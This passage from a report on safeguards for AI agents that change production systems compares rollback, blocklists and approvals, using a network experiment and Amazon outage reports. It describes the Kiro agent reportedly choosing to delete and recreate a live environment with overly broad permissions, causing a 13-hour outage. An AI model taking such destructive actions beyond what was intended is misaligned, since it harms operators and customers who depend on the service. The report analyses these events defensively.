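| Raw commands | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
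| Restricted commands and snapshots | 7 of 20 | 2 of 4 | Not reported |
| The same, with a blocklist | 11 of 20 | 1 of 4 | Not reported |
| Structured requests with automatic rollback | Not reported | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

On the live service, structured requests took 3 steps on average, while the agent with raw commands used all 40 steps it was allowed and set up only about 85% of the required connections each time. On a real network, this would leave a half-finished change for someone to complete or reverse, which a transaction would avoid.

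The comparison does not isolate the effect of rollback, because the structured interface also gave the agent fewer ways to make a mistake, relied on engineering work done in advance, and sent its commands over a channel that the faults did not affect. Bracciale and colleagues say that their experiment cannot separate these advantages.

No run damaged an existing service with any of the interfaces. The network kept each customer's routes separate, so a mistake in one customer's routes could not spread to another's. The agents also tended to give up instead of forcing a change through. Isolation therefore protected the existing services, and there was no damage for rollback or the blocklist to prevent.

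None of the ten runs with structured requests caused damage, but with 95% confidence this rules out only damage rates above about 26%. Bracciale and colleagues suggest that network operators need a rate of about 1 in 100,000. Showing that rate directly would take around 300,000 runs without damage. Tests this small can help compare designs, but they can't establish that any design is safe enough.

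### Outages at Amazon

Reports of production outages show how AI controllers behave outside benchmarks, but the companies involved control most of the evidence. In mid-December 2025, an AWS service that shows customers their cloud costs went down. According to the *Financial Times*, as summarised by The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

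Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls", not AI, and said that any other developer tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions and leading to no customer inquiries. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as calling the AI tools' involvement a "coincidence".

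The two accounts agree on more than the dispute suggests. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (Hart, 2026) reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it changes a live system. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected because of a human error. The agent decided to delete the environment, and those permissions allowed it to. As in the PocketOS deletion, a cap on the number of changes would not have helped, because one destructive action was enough.

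Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. It did not mention rollback in its statement. If the reported 13 hours is accurate, rebuilding the environment took far longer than restoring a saved setting normally would.

The *Financial Times* reported a second incident, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who said, "We've already seen at least two production outages." Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

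Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives reported losses of 120,000 orders from an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million from one on 5 March.

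Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal Amazon briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg reports that someone removed a reference to such changes before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

Amazon disputes the link. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. By this account, the AI tool's advice contributed to the failure but a person made the change, so a safeguard that applied only to changes the AI made itself would not have caught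 it.

The reported restrictions are also in dispute:

| Reported restriction | Amazon's position |
|---|---|
| Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | Denies adding approval rules for engineers who use AI tools |
| "Controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop | The phrase comes from an internal note by a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell |
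| A 90-day period of extra approvals, documentation and automated checks on critical systems | Its public statement says only that it fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance |

Extra approvals slow changes down, so they work partly as a cap on the rate of change. Unlike a token bucket, they also let someone reject a bad change.

AI can contribute to outages without making any changes itself. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that companies are hurrying to fix security flaws that AI has found, and that some of the fixes have caused system failures. A limit on how fast an AI controller can make changes would not slow these fixes, because people make them, but staged releases and automatic rollback would still help.

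Another option is to let an agent investigate incidents but leave the decision to a person, as the team that runs Kiro's own servers does. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that diagnosed a failure at night in under 14 minutes and recommended next steps. An engineer then chose the action. The agent only read information in 96.9% of its tool calls, so the team can place controls on the rest without slowing most of the agent's work. This is the developer's account of its own product, and the 14-minute figure comes from one incident.

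### The evidence by system

The table includes two earlier simulations for comparison. None of these results comes from varying only a limit on the rate of change, so the evidence for such limits still comes mainly from arithmetic and from experience with systems that don't learn.

| System | Setting | Safeguard | Measured effect | Does a comparison isolate the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling controllers | Live data centres and two commercial sites | Checks on each action and a return to conventional control | Energy savings of about 30%, 9% and 13% | No |
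| Azure SQL indexing | Live databases | Automatic reversal of indexes that slow queries | Query performance before and after each change | No; it tests each index, not the value of reversal |
| SOL | Servers with deliberate failures | Safe defaults, performance checks and clean-up | Agents kept operating safely | Yes, for the failures tested |
| Framework of Lizos and colleagues | Simulated 5G and 6G network | Rollback and a cap, with other defences | Recovery in 8 minutes instead of 45 | No |
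| Kumar's radio controllers | Simplified radio cell | Return to an older controller | Average shortfall of 20.5 with immediate rollback and 47.0 without | Yes |
| STRATUS on AIOpsLab | 13 failures in test applications | Undo after an unsuccessful repair | 9 repaired with undo, 3 without | Yes, but it counts repairs, not harm |
| STRATUS on SREGym | 90 failures in test applications | The same | 78.5% repaired, or 61.1% with noise | No |
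| InfraBench agents | 12 infrastructure tasks | None during the task | 91.5% of checks passed for working now, 80.9% for lasting repairs | No safeguard tested |
| ANI-Gamut | Emulated network | Structured requests with checks and rollback | 6 of 6 live changes succeeded, against 0 of 6 with raw commands; no damage in either case | No; several features changed together |
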